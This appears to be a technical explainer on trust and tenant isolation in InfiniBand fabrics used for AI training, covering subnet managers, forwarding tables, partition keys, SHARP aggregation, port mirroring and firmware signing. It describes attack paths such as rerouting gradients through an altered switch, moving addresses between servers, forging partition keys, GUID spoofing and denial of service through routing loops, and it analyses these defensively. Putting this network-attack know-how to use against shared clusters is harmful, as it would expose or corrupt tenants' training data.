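# Trust in InfiniBand Fabrics: Subnet Managers, Partition Keys and Switch Firmware

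## What is an InfiniBand fabric, and whom does a tenant trust in it?

InfiniBand is a networking standard for linking servers in a data center closely enough to work on a single computation. Supercomputers use it, and so do many of the clusters on which companies train AI models. An InfiniBand network is called a fabric, and consists of switches, cables and the network adapters in the servers. A program called the subnet manager (SM) finds every device, gives each an address, works out the routes and writes them into the switches. It also sets the boundaries between tenants, the customers who rent servers on the same fabric. A tenant who trains a model there sends its data through equipment that someone else configures, and relies on that configuration to keep the data private.

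More than 180 companies came together in August 1999 to write the InfiniBand standard. According to *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* (Schmitt, Graham and colleagues, 2019), processors were getting faster while memory and networks held them back, and the companies wanted a network with as little delay as possible. They designed it for clusters with no direct link to the Internet and left out packet encryption. Oracle, which now rents InfiniBand clusters to customers who may not trust one another, describes the original setting as a single trusted administrative domain with many users but no adversaries. Most security questions about InfiniBand come from using it outside that setting.

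InfiniBand has a minority share of the fast-growing market for AI cluster networks. Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard of offices and data centers, took more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), and about two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in that quarter, but Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) attributes much of the rise to upgrades by existing customers. Ethernet's lead grew in the second quarter, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, and its sales in these networks more than doubled in the third, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). Morgan (2026),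 in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, still says InfiniBand may be the first choice of many supercomputing labs and "more than a few AI centers".

### Adapters and direct memory access

In ordinary networking, the operating system handles every message. The processor copies data from the application into a buffer, the network card sends it, and the processor at the other end copies it again. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one server's adapter reads data straight out of memory and the other server's adapter writes it straight into memory, so neither processor has to copy it. In an AI cluster, this can be the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the training computation. An InfiniBand adapter is called a host channel adapter (HCA).

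An application gives the HCA instructions through a queue pair, a send queue and a receive queue that form one end of a connection. The operating system doesn't inspect each message, so the adapter has to do the checking. To receive data, an application first registers a region of its memory and gets a remote key (R_Key), which it passes to its partner. The adapter rejects any incoming write that lacks the right key for that connection. NVIDIA, the main maker of InfiniBand equipment, says this check is built into the silicon and that even an attacker with root access (full administrative control of the server) cannot turn it off.

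### The subnet manager and its agents

Every port has a GUID, a 64-bit identifier that stays the same across restarts. Packets cannot use the GUID as an address, so the subnet manager gives each adapter port a LID, a 16-bit local address, when the port comes up. The LID may change after a reboot. *IP over InfiniBand (IPoIB) Architecture* (Kashyap, 2006) explains the difference between the two. The GUID matters for security because operators use it to decide which tenant's partition a port joins, even though switches forward packets by LID alone.

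The subnet manager (SM) is ordinary software that can run on a server attached to the fabric. One widespread version, OpenSM, is open source. NVIDIA also sells an SM as part of UFM, a fabric manager that adds a console for administrators. Several SMs may run at once, but only one is the master and the rest stand by. Each adapter and switch runs an agent, a small piece of code that responds to the SM's queries and applies its settings.

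The SM and the agents communicate in management datagrams (MADs), packets with a standard format for queries and commands. The SM configures devices with one kind of MAD, the subnet management packet (SMP). SMPs have a dedicated queue pair and a dedicated lane on every link. Some SMPs list the ports to leave by, so they can reach a switch that has no forwarding table yet. This lets the SM set up an unconfigured fabric. It sends SMPs outward from its own port, learns how the devices are connected, computes paths, assigns LIDs, fills in the forwarding tables and activates the links. Afterwards it periodically sweeps the fabric for changes, and agents send it alerts, called traps, when a link goes down or a packet breaks a rule.

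Ethernet leaves more forwarding decisions to the individual switch than InfiniBand does. An Ethernet switch that does not know where an address is may send the packet out of several ports, whereas an InfiniBand packet follows the tables that the SM wrote. Oracle's Ethernet clusters also require a server to authenticate through the 802.1X protocol before it can reach the RDMA network, and the authentication system sits on a separate network. InfiniBand has no equivalent check at the port. The SM must configure an adapter over the fabric, so a tenant's machine routinely exchanges packets with the SM.

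NVIDIA presents central control as a security advantage because no server can change the network's settings by itself. That seems right when the threat is a hostile tenant, provided the devices can distinguish the real SM from a fake. Central control offers little protection against whoever controls the real SM.

### One packet from server A to server B

Training splits work across servers. Each server computes gradients, numbers that indicate how to adjust the model, and the servers combine their gradients before taking the next step. Suppose servers A and B belong to the same tenant, the subnet manager (SM) has already brought up the fabric, and A has a block of gradients to send to B.

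1. Software on A needs a path to B. It can ask subnet administration, the part of the SM that answers queries. The reply is a path record, which Rosenstock (2013), in *Subnet Management (SM) and Subnet Adminstration (SA) in OpenFabrics*, breaks down into the two LIDs, a service level (the packet's priority class), a maximum packet size, a partition key and a few other properties. The SM decided which LIDs the ports have and which partition they share.

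2. The two servers open a connection. They exchange queue pair numbers, and B's software registers the GPU memory where the gradients should land and sends A the address and the R_Key. These are the tenant's own decisions. The partition is not: an application picks an entry from a table that the SM has filled in, and cannot supply a partition key of its own.

3. A's application puts a write request in its queue. The adapter reads the gradients from memory, cuts them into packets with at most 4,096 bytes of data each, and adds the headers: B's LID, the service level, the partition key, B's queue pair number and a sequence number. The first packet also carries the memory address and the R_Key. Finally the adapter appends two checksums.

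4. The packet reaches the first switch. If the SM has turned on partition enforcement for that port, the switch compares the partition key with its list and drops the packet on a mismatch. (The standard makes this optional for switches; adapters always check.) The switch then looks up B's LID in its forwarding table, which, in the definition of NVIDIA's *Common Abbreviations and Acronyms*, gives the output port for each LID. Here too the SM decided. The switch controls little more than the timing, since it holds the packet until the next device has room for it.

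5. Each further switch does the same lookup. Oracle puts the delay at roughly 500 nanoseconds per switch. Nothing in the packet records which switches it has crossed.

6. B's adapter tests the checksums, the partition key, the sequence number and the R_Key. If all are in order it writes the gradients into GPU memory and sends back an acknowledgment.

The tenant chose the memory, the partner and when to send, and the SM determined nearly everything else. If the optional adaptive routing feature is enabled, though, a switch selects among several permitted output ports according to traffic. Another optional feature, NVIDIA's SHARP, saves the servers work by having switches add up gradients from many servers and pass on the sum, which requires the switches to read the gradients.

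Even without SHARP, none of the six steps hides the gradients from a switch. NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that aren't used in any cryptographic operation. They travel in the packet as plain numbers, so any device on the route that can read the packet can read them. The checksums catch accidental damage, but computing them requires no secret. A device that altered the gradients could therefore attach new checksums, and B's adapter would accept the altered packet.

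### The cluster's other networks

A server usually sits on three networks, and a promise about one does not cover the others. Oracle distinguishes them by purpose. The front-end network connects the server to storage, other cloud services and sometimes the Internet. The back-end network connects servers to one another for RDMA, and InfiniBand and Ethernet are competing options for it. The accelerator interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, lets GPUs read and write one another's memory directly, within one server or across a few.

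A gradient may well cross NVLink before it crosses InfiniBand. A separate program, confusingly named NVIDIA Fabric Manager, manages NVLink, and InfiniBand partition keys have no effect there. Evidence that an operator has partitioned the InfiniBand fabric properly therefore does not show whether NVLink is also partitioned properly.

### Signing, secure boot, measurement and attestation

Switches and adapters run firmware, the low-level software inside a device, and four terms come up whenever people ask whether it is genuine.

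The maker first computes a hash of the firmware file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. A device that holds the matching public key can check the signature before it installs the file. A valid signature shows that the maker approved exactly this file, but not that the file is free of flaws. An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature.

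Secure boot repeats the check at every start. The chip first runs a small piece of code that nobody can change. This code checks the signature on the next piece and runs it only if the signature is good, and each later piece does the same for the one after it. Nothing checks the first piece, which is called a root of trust, so everyone has to assume that it is correct.

Measurement records the firmware or settings a device is about to use but does not block them. The device hashes them and stores the hash where later software cannot overwrite it.

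Attestation delivers that record to an outside verifier. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, the device signs the number together with its measurements, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. In a fabric, attestation is limited because the verifier needs a trustworthy list of expected values and the report covers only what the device measured. Even if a switch's firmware hashes all match, the verifier learns nothing about its forwarding table unless the switch measured that too.

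A protection can exist without the customer knowing that it works. Oracle, for example, has enabled a feature in its adapters that rejects firmware without a valid signature. Oracle's staff can check whether the feature is on in a particular adapter today. A tenant who wants to know without taking Oracle's word for it needs separate evidence, such as an attestation report that the tenant's own software verifies.

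### Four parties who could do harm

A tenant wants confidentiality, integrity and availability from a fabric. Confidentiality means that no outsider reads the tenant's data, integrity means that nobody alters it, and availability means that the network keeps running.

Another tenant with root access is the attacker in the weakest position, but gets the most attention. Cloud companies often rent AI servers as bare metal, meaning the customer gets the whole machine with none of the provider's software running underneath. Oracle treats these customers as possible sources of forged management packets, false identities and floods of traffic. NVIDIA's security guidance likewise concentrates on impostor SMs and untrusted adapters. This attacker has to work through its own adapter. If the SM accepts that adapter under a victim's GUID, confidentiality is at risk, and if other devices obey its management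 packets, so is everything else. Availability is the easiest target, because a tenant can flood the SM with requests or copy a neighbor's GUID in the hope that the SM will shut out both machines as duplicates.

An attacker who takes over the management software already has the control a hostile tenant hopes to gain, which puts all three promises at risk. The attacker may get in with a stolen password or through a bug in the administrators' console, without first sending a packet across the fabric. Devices accept the intruder's commands because the SM holds the right keys. Gradients do not normally pass through the SM, so to read them the intruder must still change a route or a partition to send the data to a machine under their control. An alert operator might notice such a change. Disrupting availability is easier, since one bad set of forwarding tables can stop every job on the fabric.

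The operator already has these powers, along with access to the cables and the choice of firmware. Keys and allow-lists keep impostors out, but they don't restrain the operator, who sets them. Devices also report violations to the SM, which the operator runs, and at Oracle the company's own security team investigates. Most tenants will judge that a large cloud provider has little to gain from spying on its customers, and they are probably right. But "the operator" also includes a single employee with the right access, or a company under a government order. The threat is mainly to confidentiality and integrity. An operator can also switch the network off, but the tenant would notice, and a contract can deal with that.

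Someone who alters switch firmware works below the SM. This could be an outsider who tampered with the equipment before delivery, an intruder with administrator rights on the switch, or the operator. The SM gets most of its information about a switch from the agent inside it, which is part of what the attacker has changed. NVIDIA warns operators not to believe what an untrusted adapter reports about its own identity. The same reasoning applies to a switch, since altered firmware could report the forwarding table that the SM wrote while the switch uses another. What the attacker can do depends on the chip, because forwarding happens in hardware and the attacker can use only the functions it offers, such as copying packets to a second port. Within those limits, all three promises are at risk, and the SM may not detect a problem by querying the switch.

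## What can the subnet manager see, change and redirect?

The subnet manager (SM) sets which switches carry a tenant's packets and can change their route at any time. It does not need to read the tenant's data to do this, and normally never receives it. The harm from a changed route depends mostly on what the new route passes through.

The open-source OpenSM is the best-documented SM. NVIDIA's current manager, MLNXSM, derives from it, according to NVIDIA's *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes v5.27.1* (2026). NVIDIA may have changed some default settings, but the basic cycle is probably the same.

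### The management cycle

On a new fabric, no port has a LID yet. O'Reilly's *Scenario*, an excerpt from an InfiniBand textbook, describes how the SM therefore starts with subnet management packets (SMPs) that list their own exit ports. The device at the end of the list replies with its GUID, its type and its number of ports. The SM then adds one more port to the list and queries the next device. It repeats this until it has a map of every switch, adapter and cable.

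Next the SM assigns LIDs. Only 49,151 of the 65,536 possible values can belong to a single port, which limits the size of a fabric, according to Tasoulas, Gran and colleagues in *Towards the InfiniBand SR-IOV vSwitch Architecture*. OpenSM saves each port's GUID and LID in a file so that a restarted SM can give the port the same address. An administrator can make OpenSM assign new LIDs to all the servers, but Debian's manual page for the program, *OPENSM(8)*, warns that this may disrupt traffic on a running fabric.

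The subnet manager then computes the paths. OpenSM's default method, Min Hop, first counts the hops from each switch port to each LID. Then, switch by switch, it picks an output port for every LID. If several ports are equally close, it picks the one assigned the fewest LIDs so far, which spreads traffic over the cables.

Some of the other routing methods add rules to prevent deadlock, in which packets wait for one another in a circle and block all the links in it. This can happen because a switch holds each packet until there is room ahead. Preventing it can take a lot of computation. When Tasoulas and colleagues simulated a fabric with 11,664 servers and 1,620 switches, one method took 67 seconds to compute the routes and another almost 11 hours.

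The SM writes the results into the switches in blocks, with the entries for 64 LIDs in each SMP. The simulated fabric used 208 blocks per switch, so a complete rewrite took at least 1,620 × 208 = 336,960 SMPs. Changing a single entry on one switch takes one SMP. (Management keys, if the operator has set them, are meant to stop anyone but the SM from sending it.)

After that, OpenSM sweeps the fabric every 10 seconds by default. A light sweep only queries ports for their state, as a copy of the source code in DragonFly BSD's *osm state mgr* shows. If a device sends a trap or the topology has changed, OpenSM does a heavy sweep, which rediscovers the fabric but keeps any route that does not have to change.

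An administrator can override the computed routes by giving certain ports a higher weight, so that routes through them count as longer, or by loading complete forwarding tables from a file. When it loads these tables, OpenSM makes no further checks, not even whether a port has a cable in it, and according to NVIDIA's *OpenSM* it ignores later changes to the topology. Anyone who controls the SM's configuration can therefore send a tenant's traffic along any route that the cables allow, and the change may look like legitimate tuning.

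### Metadata and payload

The data the SM uses to manage the subnet reveals a good deal about tenants. Its map shows where each server is, and its partition list shows which servers belong together. If the operator gives each tenant a partition, the list also shows how many servers each tenant has.

Path queries also give the subnet manager information about who is communicating with whom. Some of OpenSM's routing methods require an application to request a path record for every route it uses, because the reply includes the service level needed to avoid deadlock. However, a log of these queries would be an incomplete record of a tenant's connections, because software can store and reuse replies.

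The management software can also read traffic counters from every port. If an administrator turns it on, OpenSM's experimental performance manager collects them every 180 seconds by default. The tools in NVIDIA's *Appendix* can read more detailed counters, including the number of packets for each type of operation and how long data waited to leave a port. Training alternates between computing and exchanging gradients, so someone who sampled these counters often enough could probably estimate how long a training step takes and when a job stalls. With one reading every three minutes, they could tell little more than whether the job was running and how heavily it used the network.

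Management software around the SM may also hold information about jobs. NVIDIA documents an integration between UFM, its fabric manager, and Slurm, a scheduler that assigns jobs to servers. The manager for SHARP, the feature in which switches add up gradients, issues a separate key for each job, so it has to track which jobs exist. An AI company might well consider the size and timing of its training runs confidential, and the operator can learn both without reading any data packets.

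The SM does not receive the gradients, prompts or model weights that other endpoints exchange, because the switches deliver only packets addressed to it to its port.

That separation is weaker when the SM runs inside a switch, an option that NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager* documents. Tenant data then passes through the same box as the SM, although the forwarding chip handles the data and a separate processor runs the SM. An intruder in such an SM has some access to the switch and could try to gain more. NVIDIA limits this version to 2,048 nodes and does not support SHARP or adaptive routing in it, so large AI clusters probably run their SM elsewhere.

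### A fabric with four servers

Suppose a fabric has four servers, two leaf switches and two spine switches. Servers A and C plug into ports 1 and 2 of Leaf 1, and servers B and D plug into ports 1 and 2 of Leaf 2. On both leaf switches, port 3 leads to Spine 1 and port 4 leads to Spine 2. On both spine switches, port 1 leads to Leaf 1 and port 2 leads to Leaf 2. One tenant rents A and B, and another rents C and D.

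The SM gives the servers LIDs 1 to 4. Min Hop then produces the following tables, in which each number is an output port. (The switches have LIDs of their own, which the table leaves out.)

| Destination | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Spine 1 | Spine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID 1 (server A) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| LID 2 (server B) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| LID 3 (server C) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| LID 4 (server D) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

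A packet from A to B carries destination LID 2. Leaf 1 sends it out of port 3 to Spine 1, Spine 1 sends it out of port 2 to Leaf 2, and Leaf 2 sends it out of port 1 to B. The acknowledgment carries destination LID 1 and returns through Leaf 2, Spine 1 and Leaf 1.

Now the SM changes one entry on Leaf 1, so that packets for LID 2 leave through port 4 instead of port 3. The next packet from A goes to Spine 2. That switch already has an entry for LID 2, so it sends the packet to Leaf 2, which delivers it to B as before. The acknowledgments still return through Spine 1, because their route depends on other entries.

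A few packets may arrive out of order at the moment of the change. After that, neither server can detect much difference, because the packets have the same addresses and keys and cross the same number of switches. At most, the delay changes slightly if Spine 2 is busier than Spine 1.

### What an attacker needs besides a new route

The detour through Spine 2 does no harm if Spine 2 is an ordinary switch, since it forwards the gradients and keeps no copy. To read them, an attacker needs something on the route that captures packets, such as altered switch firmware or a copying function in the switch. The attacker can then get a copy of the gradients while B still receives them. If the switch can also change packets, the attacker can alter the gradients, because the checksums don't prevent it.

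This attack requires no change to the partitions, because A's packets still enter and leave the fabric at the same ports, where switches normally check partition keys.

Capturing the data on a server is harder. Suppose the attacker controls D, and the SM points Leaf 2's entry for LID 2 at port 2, where D is. Leaf 2 will drop the packets if it enforces partitions on that port, as OpenSM configures switches to do by default. The SM can get past this by adding D to the partition of A and B. But the packets still carry B's address, a queue pair number that D did not open and an R_Key that D did not issue, so an ordinary adapter will discard them. The SM has misdelivered the packets to D, but D's software never sees their contents unless someone has modified the adapter to pass them on. B receives nothing, and A's connection fails after some retries.

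The SM could instead make D the proper holder of B's address. Tasoulas and colleagues built a benign version of this to move a virtual machine between servers without changing its address. They modified OpenSM to swap the two servers' LIDs and move the GUID with the machine, and tried it on a test network with two InfiniBand switches. The method skips path computation. For the fabric with 11,664 servers, they calculated that a move would take between 1 and 3,240 SMPs, depending on how many switches had to change.

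An attacker would have a harder time than Tasoulas and colleagues did, because their virtual machine kept its memory when it moved. D has none of B's open connections, so the attacker would have to wait until A connected again, answer in B's place and give A an R_Key for D's own memory. To stay hidden, D would also have to pass the gradients on to the real B about as fast as A sent them. Training software that checked its partner's identity cryptographically would defeat this attack. Tasoulas and colleagues did not test such an attack, but their experiment shows that the SM can move an address to another machine on a working fabric.

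Denial of service needs none of this preparation. If the SM sets an entry to port 255, the switch drops every packet for that LID. Tasoulas and colleagues suggest doing this briefly during a move to avoid deadlocks. A routing loop would do more damage. If Leaf 2 sent B's packets to Spine 2, and Spine 2 sent them to Leaf 1, they would circle through all four switches until a timeout removed them. They could also hold up a second tenant's packets from D to C, which use two of the same links. Both tenants would quickly notice their jobs slowing down or stopping.

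NVIDIA's utilities can print a switch's forwarding table or trace the path between two LIDs. ibdiagnet, described in NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual*, checks the routing tables for errors and for loops that could cause deadlock. Such checks should find the loop through the four switches. The detour through Spine 2 is harder to catch because it is a valid route. To notice it, the operator would need to compare the current tables with a saved copy of the intended ones and investigate any differences.

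With adaptive routing, an attacker may not have to change a route. Leaf 1 could send A's packets through either spine depending on traffic, so an attacker who had altered Spine 2 would receive some of the gradients anyway. These would be enough to expose some of the data, but not to reconstruct every update.

### Port mirroring

A switch with port mirroring copies the traffic of one port to another, where an administrator can analyze it. This would give an attacker who controls the SM the missing way to capture traffic, without altering firmware. The evidence is mixed on whether InfiniBand switches support it. NVIDIA's *Port Mirroring* documents it as a normal feature of the company's switch software, useful for detecting intrusions and measuring delay, but NVIDIA support staff say that it works only on Ethernet devices.

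At least one InfiniBand switch chip could copy the traffic on its ports. FreeBSD includes the source code (*ibmirror.c*) of a diagnostic program with a 2004–2009 copyright notice from Voltaire, a maker of InfiniBand equipment. The program supports only one chip model, made by Mellanox (later bought by NVIDIA), with up to 36 ports. It can have the switch copy what a port receives, what it transmits, or both. The switch can send the copies to another of its own ports, or wrap them in new packets and send them to any LID on the fabric. The second option would let an attacker receive the copies on a server far from the victim's route.

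The program configures all this with SMPs, the same kind of packet that carries forwarding tables, so the SM's ordinary powers were enough to copy a tenant's traffic on that chip. Because the victim's packets would have kept their normal route, checking the forwarding entries for the victim's LID would not have revealed the copying.

NVIDIA denies that its newer switches support port mirroring. In the forum thread *How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*, a customer, pbayyareddy, asked how to set it up on an MQM9700, a Quantum-2 switch. The reply was that port mirroring on InfiniBand switches "is not possible" because of their design and the InfiniBand specification. The copy of the exchange is undated, but it probably took place before mid-November 2024, because a higher-numbered thread on the same forum, *Infiniband nic State down but physical state linkUp*, contains a log from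 November 7 of that year. Mellanox support had earlier told jc, who asked about the older SB7700 in *Physical Loopbacks on IB switches*, only that this model did not support mirroring.

NVIDIA's answer about the MQM9700 is too broad as a statement about InfiniBand in general, given what ibmirror did. It is still the best evidence available about Quantum-2, and it makes it unlikely that an operator, or an intruder in the SM, can turn on mirroring there through a supported setting. It is weaker evidence about someone who can replace the firmware, because NVIDIA did not say whether the chip lacks the necessary circuits or the software merely offers no way to use them. The answer's general wording would also cover Quantum-X800, the next generation of switches, but an answer about an MQM9700 does not show whether those switches can mirror traffic.

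### Switches that add up gradients

SHARP gives switches a legitimate reason to read a tenant's data. Training software relies heavily on all-reduce, an operation in which every server contributes a list of numbers and gets back the element-by-element sum of all the lists. Without SHARP, the servers pass the numbers around and add them themselves. SHARP moves the addition into the switches.

Suppose one tenant now rents all four servers, and the gradients for one parameter of the model are 5 on A, 2 on C, −1 on B and 4 on D. Leaf 1 adds 5 and 2 and sends 7 to Spine 1. Leaf 2 adds −1 and 4 and sends 3. Spine 1 adds these and sends the total, 10, back to all four servers. Each leaf switch receives the individual gradients of its own servers, but Spine 1 receives only the two partial sums. An attacker who wanted one server's gradients would therefore do better to alter a leaf switch than Spine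 1.

NVIDIA says SHARP halves the data that servers transfer. The company designed the first version for small messages in scientific computing. The second version could handle the large messages of AI training, but only for one job at a time. In June 2021 NVIDIA reported that this version sped up training of the language model BERT by 17 percent. The third version, on Quantum-2 switches, lets many jobs use the feature at once, which a cloud provider with several tenants needs. NVIDIA also cites an unnamed large service provider that gained 10 to 20 percent on its AI workloads.

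NVIDIA's keys for SHARP protect the messages that configure the switches for a job, but they do not hide the numbers from the switches. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) points out that a switch can read confidential values and can also change them without the program noticing. In the example, if Spine 1 returned 11 instead of 10, all four servers would agree on the wrong answer, and none would have the other servers' gradients to check it against.

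*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA has no built-in encryption. A tenant who wants to hide gradients from the switches therefore has to add it. With ordinary end-to-end encryption, only the servers at the two ends hold the key. If the switches added the encrypted values together, the servers could not decrypt the result, so the tenant has to choose between this kind of encryption and SHARP.

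One response is to accept the exposure. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which describes an earlier system for adding up gradients in switches, suggests that users might forgo encryption for training traffic because the speedup is so large. That is reasonable for a company that owns its cluster and trusts its staff, but harder to defend for a tenant on rented equipment.

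Another possibility is to give the switches the keys, but then the tenant has to trust the switches again, which is what the tenant was trying to avoid. Chrapek and colleagues add that when routes change dynamically, nobody knows in advance which switches will take part, so all of them would need the keys. Decrypting and re-encrypting at every switch would also add delay.

Chrapek and colleagues propose a form of encryption that lets switches add values without decrypting them. Each server adds a secret pseudorandom number, called a mask, to its value before sending it. The switches add up the masked values. The servers share the secrets used to generate the masks, so they can subtract the sum of the masks from the result. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as on a clock, so a masked value does not reveal how large the original was.

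For instance, suppose two servers hold the values 5 and 7, and totals wrap around at 100. If the masks are 40 and 81, the servers send 45 and 88. The switch adds these to get 133, which wraps around to 33. The masks add up to 121, which wraps around to 21. Subtracting 21 from 33 gives 12, the correct sum, and the switch never received the 5 or the 7.

The system reached about 80 percent of the network's normal throughput. Fractional numbers, which training mostly uses, require a trade-off among precision, security and message size. The scheme mainly defends against eavesdropping, so it does not by itself protect against a switch that returns a false sum.

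The tenant has at least some control over whether to use SHARP. NVIDIA documents settings that let a training program turn it on or off, including for a particular group of processes. With SHARP off, switches no longer need to read the gradients, so the tenant can then add end-to-end encryption.

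## How do partition keys separate tenants, and what do they leave open?

InfiniBand separates tenants with partitions, which are groups of ports that may exchange packets. The subnet manager (SM) decides which ports belong to each partition. Every data packet carries a partition key (P_Key) that identifies its partition, and adapters and switches drop packets whose key does not match their tables. This keeps one tenant's servers from reaching another's, as long as the SM has the right list of members and the devices check the keys.

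### The format and the matching rule

A P_Key has 16 bits. The low 15 bits hold the partition number, which allows 32,768 values. The top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Setting the top bit adds 0x8000, so 0x0001 means limited membership of partition 1 and 0x8001 means full membership.

Two keys, a and b, match if their low 15 bits are equal and at least one of them has the top bit set. As a formula, with & for bitwise AND and | for bitwise OR:

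`(a & 0x7FFF) == (b & 0x7FFF)` and `((a | b) & 0x8000) != 0`

| Key in the packet | Key in the receiver's table | Same partition number? | At least one full member? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x8001 | 0x8001 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 0x8001 | 0x0001 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 0x0001 | 0x0001 | Yes | No | Drop |
| 0x8001 | 0x8002 | No | Yes | Drop |
| 0x0001 | 0x8002 | No | Yes | Drop |

The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a limited member can both send to a full member and receive from it. (The explanation of a diagram in NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* has limited members only receiving, but that contradicts the definition in the same guide. A server that could not send would also be unable to acknowledge what it received.)

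Limited membership is useful for shared equipment. If a storage server is a full member and its clients are limited members, every client can reach the storage but no client can reach another. In training, all the servers in a job must reach each other to exchange gradients, so Oracle makes each server a full member of its customer's partition.

An administrator defines partitions for OpenSM in a file that lists the port GUIDs in each partition. According to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, a port listed without a membership type normally becomes a limited member. An administrator who forgets to write "full" will soon notice, because the tenant's servers cannot communicate with one another. Giving two tenants the same partition number is more dangerous, because OpenSM merges the two definitions into one partition and both tenants' jobs keep running, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

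### The default partition

Every fabric also has a default partition, with the key 0x7FFF for limited members and 0xFFFF for full members. OpenSM creates it even if the administrator defines no partitions. Servers use it to reach the SM, for example to ask for a path record, so an operator cannot simply remove tenants from it.

In the same four-server fabric, suppose A and B are in partition 1 and C and D are in partition 2. If all four are also full members of the default partition, the tenants are not isolated, because A can reach C with the key 0xFFFF even though it cannot with 0x8001. If the tenants are limited members of the default partition instead, A and C both hold 0x7FFF, and two limited-member keys do not match. Both can still reach the SM, which holds 0xFFFF.

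NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommend giving each tenant its own partition and making all end nodes limited members of the default one. According to its manual, however, NVIDIA's UFM software by default adds every adapter port to that partition as a full member, so the operator has to change a setting to follow the recommendation.

Without UFM, membership in the default partition depends on OpenSM's partition file. If the file exists but has no rule for the default partition, OpenSM makes every port except its own a limited member. If the file is missing or unreadable, OpenSM makes every port a full member. Losing the file therefore lets all ports communicate with each other over the default partition, which is convenient on a private cluster but dangerous on a shared one.

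Several customers' virtual machines can run on one Oracle Exadata database system, and Oracle documents that they all use the partition key 0xFFFF unless the administrator sets up separate partitions.

A tenant with limited membership can still address every full member. Under UFM's defaults, full members include switches, routers, gateways and any machine that runs an SM. Oracle says its tenants' adapters can reach only the SM over the default partition. An operator who wants the same result has to withhold full membership from anything a tenant should not reach.

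### The check in the adapter

Suppose software on C tries to send a packet to A. It can use only the keys in C's adapter table, 0x8002 and 0x7FFF. Neither matches A's keys, 0x8001 and 0x7FFF, so A's adapter drops the packet.

Suppose C's adapter runs altered firmware that writes 0x8001 into the packet. A's adapter finds a match and accepts the packet's partition key, because it cannot check whether the SM ever gave C that key. The attacker still needs a valid queue pair number and, to write into A's memory, an R_Key, but the partition no longer keeps C's packets from A. The adapter check is therefore reliable only if tenants cannot change their adapters' firmware.

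Signed firmware is meant to prevent that. On older adapters, the server's update tool wrote directly to the adapter's flash memory, so whoever controlled the server controlled the firmware. Adapters with secure firmware, which is available on ConnectX-4 and later, block direct writes. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, the adapter verifies each new file's signature, checks that the file is for its own model, and rejects any version on a list of forbidden ones. The file must also be a secure version, because otherwise an attacker could install signed firmware that lacks these protections.

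The list of forbidden versions blocks old firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw, but only after NVIDIA has listed that version. It does not protect against flaws that NVIDIA does not know about.

Operators can enable a lock called Secure Host, which stops the server from updating the adapter's firmware or changing its permanent settings. Unlocking it requires a 64-bit key. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Host*, an operator who loses the key has to fit a jumper on the card and reinstall the firmware. A technician in the data center can do that, but a tenant renting the server remotely cannot.

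The adapter's table needs protection too, because an attacker who could write 0x8001 into it would not have to alter the firmware. The management key (M_Key) controls who may write to the table.

### The check in the switch

The switch port connected to a server can check the same keys without depending on the tenant's machine. The SM gives port 2 of Leaf 1, where C is connected, a copy of C's keys. When C's altered adapter sends a packet marked 0x8001, the switch does not find that key in the port's table and drops the packet. The operator depends on the switch's firmware and on the SM, which has to turn the check on and write the right table.

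A switch can check packets coming in from a server, packets going out to it, or both. An outgoing check on port 1, where A is, would not stop C's forged packet, since 0x8001 is one of A's keys. Outgoing checks help when packets go to the wrong receiver, as when the SM misroutes A's packets to D.

OpenSM's developers disagreed in 2007 about which direction to check. Yevgeny Kliteynik proposed turning on only the outgoing check, because an incoming check might drop valid packets from limited members. Rosenstock (2007), in *[PATCH] opensm/osm_pkey_mgr.c*, replied that the incoming check was more useful and that the outgoing check added little to it. Rosenstock first thought that the switch port would need a full-member key for limited members' packets to pass, then withdrew this and cited a rule in the standard. Where tenants have root access, Rosenstock seems right that the incoming check matters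 more, but there is a good case for using both, as Oracle does.

Checking keys at the first switch also keeps unwanted traffic off the rest of the fabric. If only the destination adapter checks, a packet with the wrong key uses bandwidth on every link along its path before the adapter drops it. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Enhancing Security in InfiniBand Architecture* (2007), Lee and Kim simulated 16 servers in four partitions, with attackers sending packets with invalid keys at full speed. As they added attackers, the average delay rose about sixfold for high-priority traffic and 18-fold for ordinary traffic. Checking keys at the switch ports connected to servers blocked the attack. Lee and Kim assumed that each lookup took 5 nanoseconds.

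### Why subnet management packets are exempt

Subnet management packets (SMPs) pass regardless of their partition key. O'Reilly's *The SMI and Partitions* explains that the standard treats each device's subnet management interface, which handles SMPs, as a member of every partition. The receiver does not check the key, and the sender may use any value, though the convention is 0xFFFF.

The exemption lets the SM set up a new adapter, which has no useful partition table until the SM writes one using SMPs. If the adapter applied the partition check to those packets, a wrong or empty table could block the only program able to repair it.

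Partitions do not restrict SMPs from a tenant. If nothing else stopped C, it could send an SMP to A's adapter or to a switch and try to change the partition tables. M_Keys and a block on SMPs from tenants' adapters are supposed to prevent this.

Other management datagrams go through the normal partition check, so tenants need the default partition to send path queries.

### GUID spoofing

The subnet manager assigns partition keys by GUID and gets each GUID by querying the adapter, so a tenant who can change the adapter's response may be able to switch partitions. Warren described this attack in 2012 in *InfiniBand Fabric and Userland Attacks*.

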